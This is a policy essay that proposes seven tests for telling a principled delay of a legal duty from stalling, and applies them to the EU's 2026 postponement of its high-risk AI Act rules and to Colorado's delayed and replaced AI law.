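What people do about a delay is better evidence than how they argue for it, because people who want to do nothing can give good arguments, and even a stock argument can be true. The seven tests below are a synthesis of ideas from the philosophy of feasibility, the history of gradual reform, the economics of waiting, and the legal tests for excusable delay. No court, government or standards body has adopted them as a set, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones.

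| Question | What would answer it | When an outsider can know |
|---|---|---|
| Did whoever is delaying the duty accept it? | A law, a signature or a public promise | At once |
| Is there a specific constraint that time can remove? | A statement of what is missing and which duties it blocks, confirmed by someone who does not gain from delay | Usually at once |
| Does someone have the job and the money to remove it? | A named office, a budget and milestones, and later the results | Partly at once, partly during the delay |
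| Is there an end date, or a trigger that those who gain from delay do not control? | The text of the decision | At once, though a later decision may change it |
| What protects people in the meantime? | Interim limits, reporting duties or other laws, and staff to enforce them | On paper at once, in practice during the delay |
| Does the duty keep its substance? | A comparison with the original text | At once for the first changes, later for any others |
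| What happens when the new date comes? | Whether the duty applies and the authorities enforce it | Only afterwards |

Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring outside testing of hiring software. Two months before the law takes effect, the labour ministry asks for another year because only three of the ten laboratories it needs have qualified.

The government has plainly accepted the duty, and an outsider can confirm the shortage by calling the laboratories. But three laboratories are ready, so the shortage does not justify leaving every tool untested. Those three could start with the tools that screen the most applicants.

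The ministry should also be able to say who is training the other seven laboratories and what they will cost. If it says the market will provide them, nobody has been made responsible for training them.

The ministry might propose that the delay end on a fixed date or on the day the minister declares the laboratories ready. A minister who would rather not enforce the law could put off that declaration for a very long time. A trigger can be just as weak when companies control it. If the duty starts when a technical standard is complete, and the companies that must follow the standard also help to write it, they gain by writing slowly. A backstop date, on which the duty starts even if the trigger has not been met, limits the delay.

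During the extra year, the ministry could make companies report complaints from applicants and say publicly which tools they use, since neither measure needs a laboratory. The ministry might reply that discrimination law already protects applicants, which is a fair answer only if rejected applicants can find out that software rejected them.

Suppose the bill that moves the date also permanently exempts small companies. That exemption might still be sensible, but the ministry needs a separate argument for it, because a shortage of laboratories could justify at most a temporary one.

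A government is stalling if no real constraint requires the delay or nobody is working to remove that constraint, even if the new law has a firm date and good interim protection. A delay with no end date can easily become stalling, because nothing forces anyone to finish the work. Poor interim protection makes even an unavoidable delay worse for the people waiting.

What happens on the new date is valuable but limited evidence. A second postponement does not show that the first was dishonest, because a flood might have destroyed four laboratories in the eleventh month. Nor does starting the testing on time show that the year was necessary. The ministry's reason for a second extension is better evidence for an outsider. A new obstacle that nobody could have foreseen may be a fair excuse, but the ministry has little defence if the same seven laboratories are still missing and nobody has trained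 them. Dundas, who let his own date for ending the slave trade pass, had a similar problem in 1800.

### How to pass the tests without meaning it

Once people know the tests, they can design a delay that formally passes them. In mock advice, Bentham tells a politician who wants to kill a reform without openly opposing it to promise his own bill for the next session, on the grounds that the subject is too important to hurry. He should then introduce the bill when that session is almost over, which keeps his promise to the letter but changes nothing. In Cornford's version, a committee sits for two years and then produces three enormous reports on a different subject.

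A ministry could cite a shortage that it caused, give one official a small budget to fix it, and set an end date that it expects parliament to postpone. A company could publish monthly reports that measure progress by the number of meetings held.

Outsiders can make stalling harder to disguise by asking for results instead of effort. A ministry can spend a training budget and achieve nothing, but it cannot easily fake seven working laboratories that outsiders can contact. Outsiders can also consult people who would earn more from an early start, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with the makers of catalytic converters.

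Another sign is whether the government has given up some control over when the rule starts. A minister who accepts a fixed date in law takes a risk, because the rule will start then unless parliament votes again. A promise to "review" the rule next year carries no such risk. This sign is imperfect, since parliament can still vote to change the date.

Critics of a delay can abuse the tests as well. Nearly every postponement has some gap in its budget or interim rules, so a critic who applies the tests as strictly as possible can call almost any delay stalling. The tests are more useful if critics say in advance what evidence would satisfy them.

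### Telling incompetence from bad faith

Stalling does not depend on motive. A ministry that wants the testing law to fail and one that can't organise a training course may both have only three laboratories after a year, and both are stalling. But most people hear "stalling" as an accusation of dishonesty, and a few missed deadlines are weak evidence of dishonesty.

Suppose one postponement in five comes from a ministry that secretly wants the rule to fail. Such a ministry misses a given milestone 80 per cent of the time, and an honest but overworked one misses it 40 per cent of the time. After one miss, the probability of bad faith is

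(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3.

After one missed milestone, an honest explanation is still twice as likely as bad faith. A second miss raises the probability of bad faith to one half, and a third to two thirds. These increases are too large if the misses have a common cause. An honest ministry that cannot hire enough staff in January may miss every milestone that year for that reason, so the second and third misses add little evidence of bad faith.

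An outsider can learn more by comparing the delayed rule with the ministry's other work. If the ministry is late with everything, it is probably just slow. If it finishes the projects its minister likes and is late only with this rule, bad faith is more likely. Offering help is also revealing, because an overworked official will usually welcome two experts on loan from another department, while someone who wants the rule to fail has a reason to refuse them.

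Cornford thought that real dishonesty was rare and that fear explained most conduct that looked dishonest. People would rather behave well, he wrote, but are afraid that others won't. Two governments that both want a safety rule may each postpone it for this reason. Accusing either of bad faith could confirm the other's fears, but an agreement to start on the same day might solve the problem.

The remedy therefore depends partly on the motive. An overworked ministry needs staff and money, but giving more money to one that wants the rule to fail would only pay for a longer delay. In that case, parliament should give the task to someone else. Job applicants are unprotected either way, so parliament can require interim measures before anyone has established the motive.

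### When a bad rule deserves delay

All seven tests rest on the assumption that the rule is worth having. That is reasonable when a legislature has accepted the duty, but legislatures make mistakes. Suppose that shortly before the testing law starts, researchers discover that any tool that gives disabled applicants extra time fails the required test. Companies could comply only by treating those applicants worse. The government should not let the law start in that form, even though the laboratories are ready and nothing prevents it from starting.

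The government should admit that the test is wrong and change it. If parliament needs three months to do so, a three-month suspension is a principled delay, because there is no sound test yet and the time can be used to develop one. The government should state what is wrong with the test, pay someone to design a better one, set an end date for the suspension and suspend only the faulty part of the law. If it thinks the whole law is a mistake, it should ask parliament to repeal it.

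Bentham allowed a similar exception. He wrote that proposing a different measure is not a trick if the original one would stand in the way of something better. But people who dislike a rule will nearly always say that something better is possible, so their word is not enough. In the invented case, if only the software companies asked for a suspension, their request would prove little. If organisations of disabled job seekers asked for it too, the government would have much better evidence, because disabled job seekers are among the people the law should protect.

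## Was the European Union's postponement of its high-risk AI rules justified?

The invented labour ministry lacked laboratories that other people had to set up. The EU's delay is harder to defend, because much of what was missing in July 2026 was work that its own institutions and member governments had failed to finish. Some delay was hard to avoid by then, but the EU postponed more duties than the missing work required, and it had passed up earlier chances to reduce the problem.

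### How the deadline moved

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. Meeting that deadline would have given companies about 16 months to use the standards before the first high-risk rules applied. The organisations missed it and then a second deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

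The Commission's public position shifted during that year. In June 2025 it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked it to pause the rules for two years. Airbus, the French AI developer Mistral and the supermarket chain Carrefour backed the request, according to Techzine's *EU sticks to AI Act timeline despite pressure from companies*. In the letter, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*, the executives asked for time for both implementation and "further simplification" of the rules, so they wanted changes to the law as well as a delay.

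The next day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He confirmed that the high-risk rules would start in August 2026 (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if standards and guidelines were not ready. On 9 July, 43 groups, including EDRi and BEUC, urged her and two colleagues not to delay or reopen the Act (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). In September another official, Yvo Volman, ruled out an "overall moratorium". Euronews headlined this *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), but Volman's words left room for a partial delay.

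The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025. By then, a company that believed Regnier in July had spent four and a half months preparing for a date the Commission no longer defended.

The Commission also missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies therefore entered the last six months before the high-risk rules were due to apply without the standards or official help in deciding whether they needed them.

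Parliament and the Council had to act quickly because the old deadline would apply unless they changed it in time. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June. The regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

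### From a trigger to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the rules six or twelve months after the Commission found that companies had enough support, or on fixed backstop dates at the latest. That support could include standards or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission would have been judging, in part, whether its own work was good enough.

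Under the trigger, the duties for hiring tools would have applied early if the Commission had found the support adequate before 2 June 2027. A finding in January 2027, for example, would have brought them into effect in July, five months before the backstop. With fixed dates, job applicants will wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished by spring.

Parliament and Council gave up this possibility so that companies could plan. Fixed dates would "ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's March 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, shows that industry was divided. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that became law. Telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were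 in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to both standards and official guidance.

Fixed dates were probably the better choice. Under the trigger, a company might have had only six months' notice, and companies that help write the standards would have had a reason to delay them. With a fixed date, however, the rules take effect even if the support is not ready.

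### What moved and what did not

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
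| At least one "sandbox" in each country, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems | None | 2 December 2026 |

A bank therefore has 16 more months before its credit-scoring system must meet the high-risk rules. But since August 2026 it has had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, as *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) notes. The Commission is also applying the duties for general-purpose models. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

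Parliament and Council added the nudifier ban, which the Commission had not proposed. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maker of an ordinary image generator can comply by taking "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such images. No harmonised standard defines those words, and companies had only four months to comply after the regulation came into force. The ban therefore weakens the argument that companies cannot follow a general requirement until a standard explains it. But blocking one kind of image is easier than meeting rules on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

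Other changes narrowed the Act. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to make their staff literate in AI and have governments encourage literacy instead. Parliament proposed a weaker duty for companies, and a version close to that became law. The original duty had already applied for more than a year, so missing standards cannot explain the change.

AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably fall outside the rules, while software that detects a failing brake would still be covered. The change may exclude less than it appears to, because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery is also no longer under the main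 high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

In November 2025 the Commission said its amendments would not affect which AI systems the Act covers, so it expected no effect on fundamental rights. That assumption was no longer safe for the law that Parliament and the Council passed.

### The reasons given in the recitals

The European Parliament and Council explain their reasons for the 2026 regulation in its *recitals*, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law. In recital 2, they attribute "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to the late arrival of standards, national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems. In recital 40, they add that guidance and common specifications were late, and that keeping the old date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

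In the two recitals, Parliament and Council make claims about cost and difficulty, but they never say that companies could not comply. A company could have met the requirements in its own way, though without the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

The recitals also do not identify who was late. CEN and CENELEC were late with the standards the Commission had requested, the Commission was late with its guidance, and national governments were late in setting up their authorities. Those governments then voted for the delay in the Council. As with parliament's refusal to pay for auditors, the strength of the excuse depends on who uses it. A software company can fairly cite the shortage because it did not cause it, but the excuse is weaker from a government that never appointed its authority, since that government is citing its own inaction.

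The Supreme Court refused to give Little Rock's school board more time because the board's own state had caused the obstacle, but that reasoning applies only partly to the EU. In Arkansas, the officials who resisted were part of the government that had the duty to desegregate. If the EU had refused any delay, companies would have suffered the consequences of mistakes made by public bodies. A vote also could not have produced finished standards by August, whereas the South African government could have let hospitals give out nevirapine immediately.

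More seriously, the missing work did not block everything the EU postponed. According to recital 43, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed uses that currently need a certifier. The shortage of certifiers was therefore no reason to postpone the rules for hiring or credit.

Some of the postponed duties do not depend on technical standards. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace, and an organisation that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Employers do need to know whether a system is high-risk, which the Commission's missing guidelines were supposed to explain. But the Act lists hiring software by name, so most employers that use it to rank applicants could have worked out that it was covered.

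### One copy before the deadline

Recital 39 explains who can use the grandfather clause in Article 111. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling units "of the same type and model" without complying with those rules. It could sell one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and ten thousand more over the following years, all exempt. A rival that launched a safer tool two days later would have to comply from its first sale.

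The exemption ends when the company changes the design, but the regulation is inconsistent about how large the change must be. The recital first allows sales to continue only while the design "remains unchanged", then requires compliance after a "significant change". Article 111 refers to significant changes, so that is probably the test that applies. Software companies will want to know whether retraining a model on last year's applicants counts as a significant change. They may also wonder what a "unit" is when customers use a tool online and never receive a copy.

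For AI in products such as medical devices, the postponement moved the cut-off by two years but the duties by only one. The 2024 Act set a single cut-off, 2 August 2026, for every high-risk system. The cut-off is now the day each set of rules starts, which for these products is in August 2028. The change addressed a problem in the old text, under which a device launched between August 2026 and August 2027 would have gone on sale before the rules applied and then had to meet them anyway. But the EU could have fixed this by moving the start date, leaving the cut-off alone, and giving the makers of those devices a little time to comply.

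The exemption is one of the most lasting effects of the postponement. Private employers may still be using exempt tools in the 2030s.

### The case for more time

A company that made hiring software in July 2026 had good reason to worry, because it had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy with no agreed way to measure it and, in some countries, no authority yet to ask. If it guessed wrong, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities might also have interpreted the same requirement differently, which would have defeated one purpose of a single European law.

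Small companies had the most to lose, since they cannot easily afford to redesign a product twice or pay lawyers to interpret vague requirements. The Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost a company no more than €10,000, but its staff later acknowledged that several of its estimates could be too low. Niestadt reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timetable reasonable.

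By the summer, the EU had itself created another reason for delay. The Commission had proposed a delay, and Parliament and Council had both backed it in March, so many companies had little reason to keep preparing. Enforcing the old date would have punished them for believing lawmakers and could have pushed useful products off the market. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. It is a strong argument for delay in July 2026, but a much weaker one for the decisions that led to that point.

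### What the savings were worth

The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. In Niestadt's breakdown, the change to the high-risk timetable accounts for €68 million to €204 million, and the AI literacy change for €222.75 million. Even at the top of its range, the delay would save companies less than the literacy change would. The literacy saving will probably be smaller than planned, because the final law kept a weaker literacy duty.

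€204 million is about 45 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The estimates cover administrative costs and leave out much of what companies spend on redesigning products. But they also leave out the harm to people from faulty systems during the postponement. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the savings estimates for the wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" in *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*.

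The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that normally compares the effects of different policies. It argued that the changes were technical and that "there are no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Within four months, the Council and Parliament had both replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates, so at least one other option existed. The EU could also have suspended fines or postponed only some of the duties. Parliament had urged the Commission in September 2025 to prepare impact assessments for all its legislative proposals, but Parliament passed this law without one.

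### How much did lobbying matter?

Companies openly asked for delay and got some of it. The chief executives wanted a two-year delay to the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. The EU postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12, but did not postpone the general-purpose duties. CCIA Europe wanted a year before existing systems had to mark AI-generated content, and got four months, less than the Commission had offered. On 12 March 2026, business groups wrote to Parliament and Council asking for AI in regulated products to come under product laws instead of the AI Act. They won this for machinery. For other products, they won only the possibility of lighter duties where existing laws already give equal protection.

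The letters prove that companies asked for these changes, but not that lawmakers would have acted differently without them, because the missed deadlines were reason enough to consider a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". That description is hard to reconcile with a law that also banned nudifiers, but the group's criticism of the high-risk delay and of wider access to sensitive personal data is more specific.

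In responses to the Commission's consultation, several business representatives wanted a new timetable, while campaigners and members of the public opposed one. Small and medium-sized companies mainly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission's proposal listed a dozen sets of guidelines that it still planned to write. Much of what small companies wanted was therefore late for the same reason as the rules.

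### What the EU could have done instead

The strongest objection to the delay is that recital 40 justifies it partly by the late arrival of *common specifications*, which only the Commission could adopt. These are technical requirements that give companies that follow them the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write them when a standards organisation misses its deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. After April 2025, the Commission knew that the standards were late.

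Starting common specifications in the autumn of 2025, even for accuracy testing alone, would at least have been an attempt to remove the constraint, though they might not have been finished by August 2026. The Commission could reply that it had reason to expect the standards soon, and that officials should not rush out technical requirements that engineers would have to replace a year later. Article 41 also requires it to consult the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts and representatives. But the Commission appoints the forum's members, and according to Uuk the forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, when it elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure.

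The EU had also shown that it could apply AI duties without standards. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It supported the duties with a code of practice instead, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains. The code tells companies what the Commission expects, although following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does. The duties also applied without fines for their first year. The EU could have treated hiring and credit systems in the same way.

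South Korea took roughly that approach. Its AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" systems, including those used for hiring and loans. Companies already have to manage the risks of these systems and tell users about them, but the science ministry is generally not imposing fines for at least a year. European companies, by contrast, have no legal duty to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027. The Korean ministry can also learn which requirements cause trouble as companies try to follow them.

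The comparison has limits. Korea's fines are at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, so suspending them removes little deterrence, and a company willing to ignore the law may not have feared them anyway. The EU also relies on 27 national enforcement systems, some of which were not ready. Pausing fines would not have helped with products that need a certificate before sale, because the certifiers were missing, so the Korean method would have suited hiring tools better than medical devices. Korea's first year is not over, so nobody yet knows how many companies have complied without the threat of a fine.

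### The seven tests in July 2026

| Question | Answer when the regulation came into force |
|---|---|
| Had the EU accepted the duty? | Yes, it enacted the high-risk rules in 2024. |
| Was there a specific constraint that time could remove? | Yes for technical requirements that depended on late standards, and for systems that needed a certifier. No for duties to inform workers and applicants. |
| Did someone have the job and the money to remove it? | Partly. CEN and CENELEC were writing the standards, but Parliament and Council asked only that support be ready "in due time". They urged the Commission to give its AI Office enough staff without setting a budget. |
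| Was there an end date? | Yes, two fixed dates that no official could postpone alone. |
| What protected people in the meantime? | Existing bans and laws on discrimination and data protection, but no interim version of the high-risk rules. |
| Did the duty keep its substance? | Mostly. The main requirements survived, with a narrower definition of safety components and a wider exemption for systems already on sale. |
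| What happens when the new date comes? | Nobody can know before December 2027. |

On this evidence, postponing the technical requirements was principled because the constraint was real, people were working on the standards, and the delay was limited in time. However, public bodies had caused much of the need for the delay. The judgement is also less certain for requirements where the Commission might have issued common specifications but did not try.

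The duties to inform people did not depend on the missing standards, so postponing them was stalling under the definition used here, even if nobody intended it. Keeping those duties would have cost companies far less than the full rules, and applicants would have learned which employers used such software. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted on this kind of interim protection when it gave carmakers their extra year.

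The two members of Parliament who led the work on the law described its purpose differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and spoke of cutting red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who had earlier worried that the Act would lose momentum if the delay were long, spoke of legal certainty and of "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Both supported the same dates, but McNamara's reason for delay should no longer apply once companies have the standards, whereas Kokalari's will still apply in December 2027.

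### Progress since July

The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how an AI company organises and checks its own work. The rest were still under development. Such a standard helps a company decide who signs off a hiring tool and how to record complaints, but it does not specify how accurate the tool must be.

One standard in the first three months is slow, but it is weak evidence about the others, because they are being developed at the same time and several could be finished close together. Outsiders have had trouble judging how close they are. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about the work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If companies and campaigners cannot see the work, they cannot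 tell whether a standard is delayed by a difficult technical problem or by a committee's lack of urgency.

The Commission's own proposal offers a way to check progress before the new deadlines. In it, the Commission treated six months as enough time for makers of listed systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to prepare once support was available, and twelve months as enough for makers of products. By that measure, the remaining support has to be ready by 2 June 2027 for listed systems and by 2 August 2027 for products. But the regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, which would leave makers of listed systems three months to use it.

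If the accuracy and data standards are still missing in June, the Commission will have time to issue common specifications for the most important requirements, as long as it has started drafting them by then. It had no draft ready in 2026. A second postponement for the same reason would be much harder to defend, because this time everyone has known from the start that the standards might be late.

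## What did delay do to AI laws in the United States?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept most of their content. Colorado enacted similar rules in May 2024, moved their start date once, and then replaced them with a narrower law before anyone had to comply. California, New York and Illinois took different approaches, while some federal politicians wanted all states to refrain from regulating AI.

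### A law signed "with reservations"

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It applied to the developers of these systems and to the *deployers* that use them, such as employers and banks. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, in which software treats people unlawfully because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait.

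Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps a deployer could take to show reasonable care. It had to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of each system and check every year that the system was not discriminating. It also had to tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, let them appeal to a human. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general.

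Colorado's AI bill passed four weeks after it was introduced, by 28 votes to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* explains that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, had written it with a Connecticut senator so that both states would have the same rules. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez went ahead alone, although the administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted a task force instead.

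Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", because he feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. The law was due to apply from 1 February 2026. He wanted companies and others to use the 21 months before then to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in an open letter to revise the law.

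### From February to June 2026

A bill to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. On 5 May, Polis, Weiser and four other Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027 (MLex, *Colorado AG, governor, Denver mayor, federal lawmakers urge delaying AI Act*, 2025).

Weiser (2025) gives the reasons in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*. He thought many deployers were unprepared for costly impact assessments, and that supervising them all would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He wanted to make developers do the assessments instead and to exempt start-ups. For deployers, he suggested that simply disclosing their use of AI might be an appropriate first step.

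The legislature did not change the date before August, when Polis called a special session. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, asked for a delay until 2027, arguing that companies probably could not disclose the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. That may have been true, but the requirement was in a proposed replacement for the law, so the difficulty of meeting it was no reason to delay the law already enacted.

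On Sunday 24 August, lawmakers thought they had a deal. According to the Alamosa Citizen, it would have simplified disclosures, let people correct their data, and changed how developers and deployers share liability. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the deal began to collapse the next morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 law than accept the compromise. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the deal "fell short", the Kiowa County Press reported.

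Rodriguez then dropped his thirteen-page rewrite and changed only the law's effective date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* calls this a "find-and-replace operation"). The Senate passed the delay 32 to 2 and the House 48 to 14. Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored Rodriguez's bill, withdrew her name and urged colleagues to vote no. "They don't want to be responsible," she said of the big technology companies, according to The Colorado Sun.

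The new date fell after the 2026 legislative session, which gave lawmakers one more chance to amend the law. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, describes this as the purpose of the delay. But the delay also weakened lawmakers' position in the next round of talks, because a company that expects a deadline to move has less reason to compromise than one that must soon obey the existing law.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

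In the autumn, Polis convened a working group of lawmakers, officials and companies. The group published a proposal on 17 March 2026, though its members said the text needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, claiming that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department entered the case on 24 April, and three days later a stay paused enforcement. Particle News notes that xAI and Weiser, the official responsible for enforcing the law, had filed jointly before the stay. It also reports that Weiser promised, two months before the law was due to start, to issue no rules and bring no cases until the legislature had finished.

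Lawmakers published the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that the 2024 law will never take effect.

| Duty in the 2024 law | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Removed, though older discrimination laws still apply |
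| Run a risk-management programme | Removed |
| Assess each system's impact and review it every year | Removed |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Give deployers information about a system (developers only) | Kept in a shorter form |
| Tell people when a system helps decide about them | Kept, with a plain explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them |
| Let people correct wrong data | Kept |
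| Let people appeal to a human | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The last change is larger than it looks because it gives companies a new kind of excuse for not offering a human appeal. The 2024 law excused a company only if an appeal was not technically feasible. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company can also argue that an appeal would cost too much. In terms of the distinction Stemplowska borrowed from Cohen, the excuse can now rest on cost as well as difficulty.

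The replacement law is stricter in a few places. Contracts can no longer make a deployer pay for a developer's discrimination, or a developer pay for a deployer's. Some banks lost an exemption, although most insurers and health-care providers remain largely outside the law. But until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

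### Worn away or repaired?

Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, predicted much of this a day after the governor signed the delay. In *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025), she warned that it gave industry another legislative session in which to weaken the law or have it repealed. The digital rights group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Even Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, was unhappy, telling Colorado Public Radio, "I've whittled this bill down."

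Polis's side can answer that nobody broke a promise, because the governor asked for changes on the day he signed the original law. In *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, Duball quotes a spokesperson who called the new law "a nation-leading model". The extra time also led to an agreement on liability, the issue that had blocked the deal in August. A court must now divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong.

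The record supports part of each account. A year earlier, Weiser had proposed replacing deployers' impact assessments with disclosure, and the new law does that. But he had wanted developers to carry out the assessments instead, and now nobody has to. He had also wanted to exempt start-ups, but the law applies to companies of every size. Weiser, Polis and Rodriguez had proposed in their 2024 letter to move away from advance disclosure, which is most of what the law still requires. Lawmakers therefore kept what the negotiators could agree on, rather than just carrying out the repair that Colorado's leaders had described at the start.

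Lawmakers were not stalling when they replaced the law in an open vote, but the delay of August 2025 is harder to defend. Its main cause was disagreement among the lawmakers themselves, which they could not fairly treat as an outside constraint. If impact assessments were the problem, they could have postponed only those and let the notices start in February.

Polis and Weiser also illustrate why motive is a poor guide to whether a delay is justified. Both asked for the same postponement in May 2025, but Polis supported a federal proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, while Weiser helped lead the state attorneys general who opposed it.

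### Rules due on the day the law starts

The 2026 law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start complying. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work, enough to fund two-fifths of a full-time position.

Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office has kept roughly to schedule. It collected informal comments until July and published draft rules on 11 August. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* committed the office to releasing a revised draft by 23 September, but the revision is dated 6 October. A public hearing followed on 26 October.

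The law covers a system only if its output materially influences a decision, so its reach depends on how the rules define "materially influence". Suppose hiring software gives an applicant a low score, a recruiter looks at the score, and the company rejects the applicant. The October draft presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the recruiter reviewed it and the outcome matched it. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant.

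The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that a recruiter may have reached the same conclusion as the software. That is possible, but the employer knows how the decision was made and the applicant does not, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence. Judge Leventhal divided the burden of proof the same way in the carmakers' case. EPIC and two other consumer groups complain instead that the draft still leaves companies ways to avoid responsibility.

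The draft rules keep the January date. Weiser has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, which amounts to an informal grace period. Crenshaw (2026) replies for the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement does not bind anyone and that the final rules will arrive too late for companies to plan for them. The Chamber wants twelve more months after the final rules appear or, failing that, a grace period or staggered dates starting with the most important duties.

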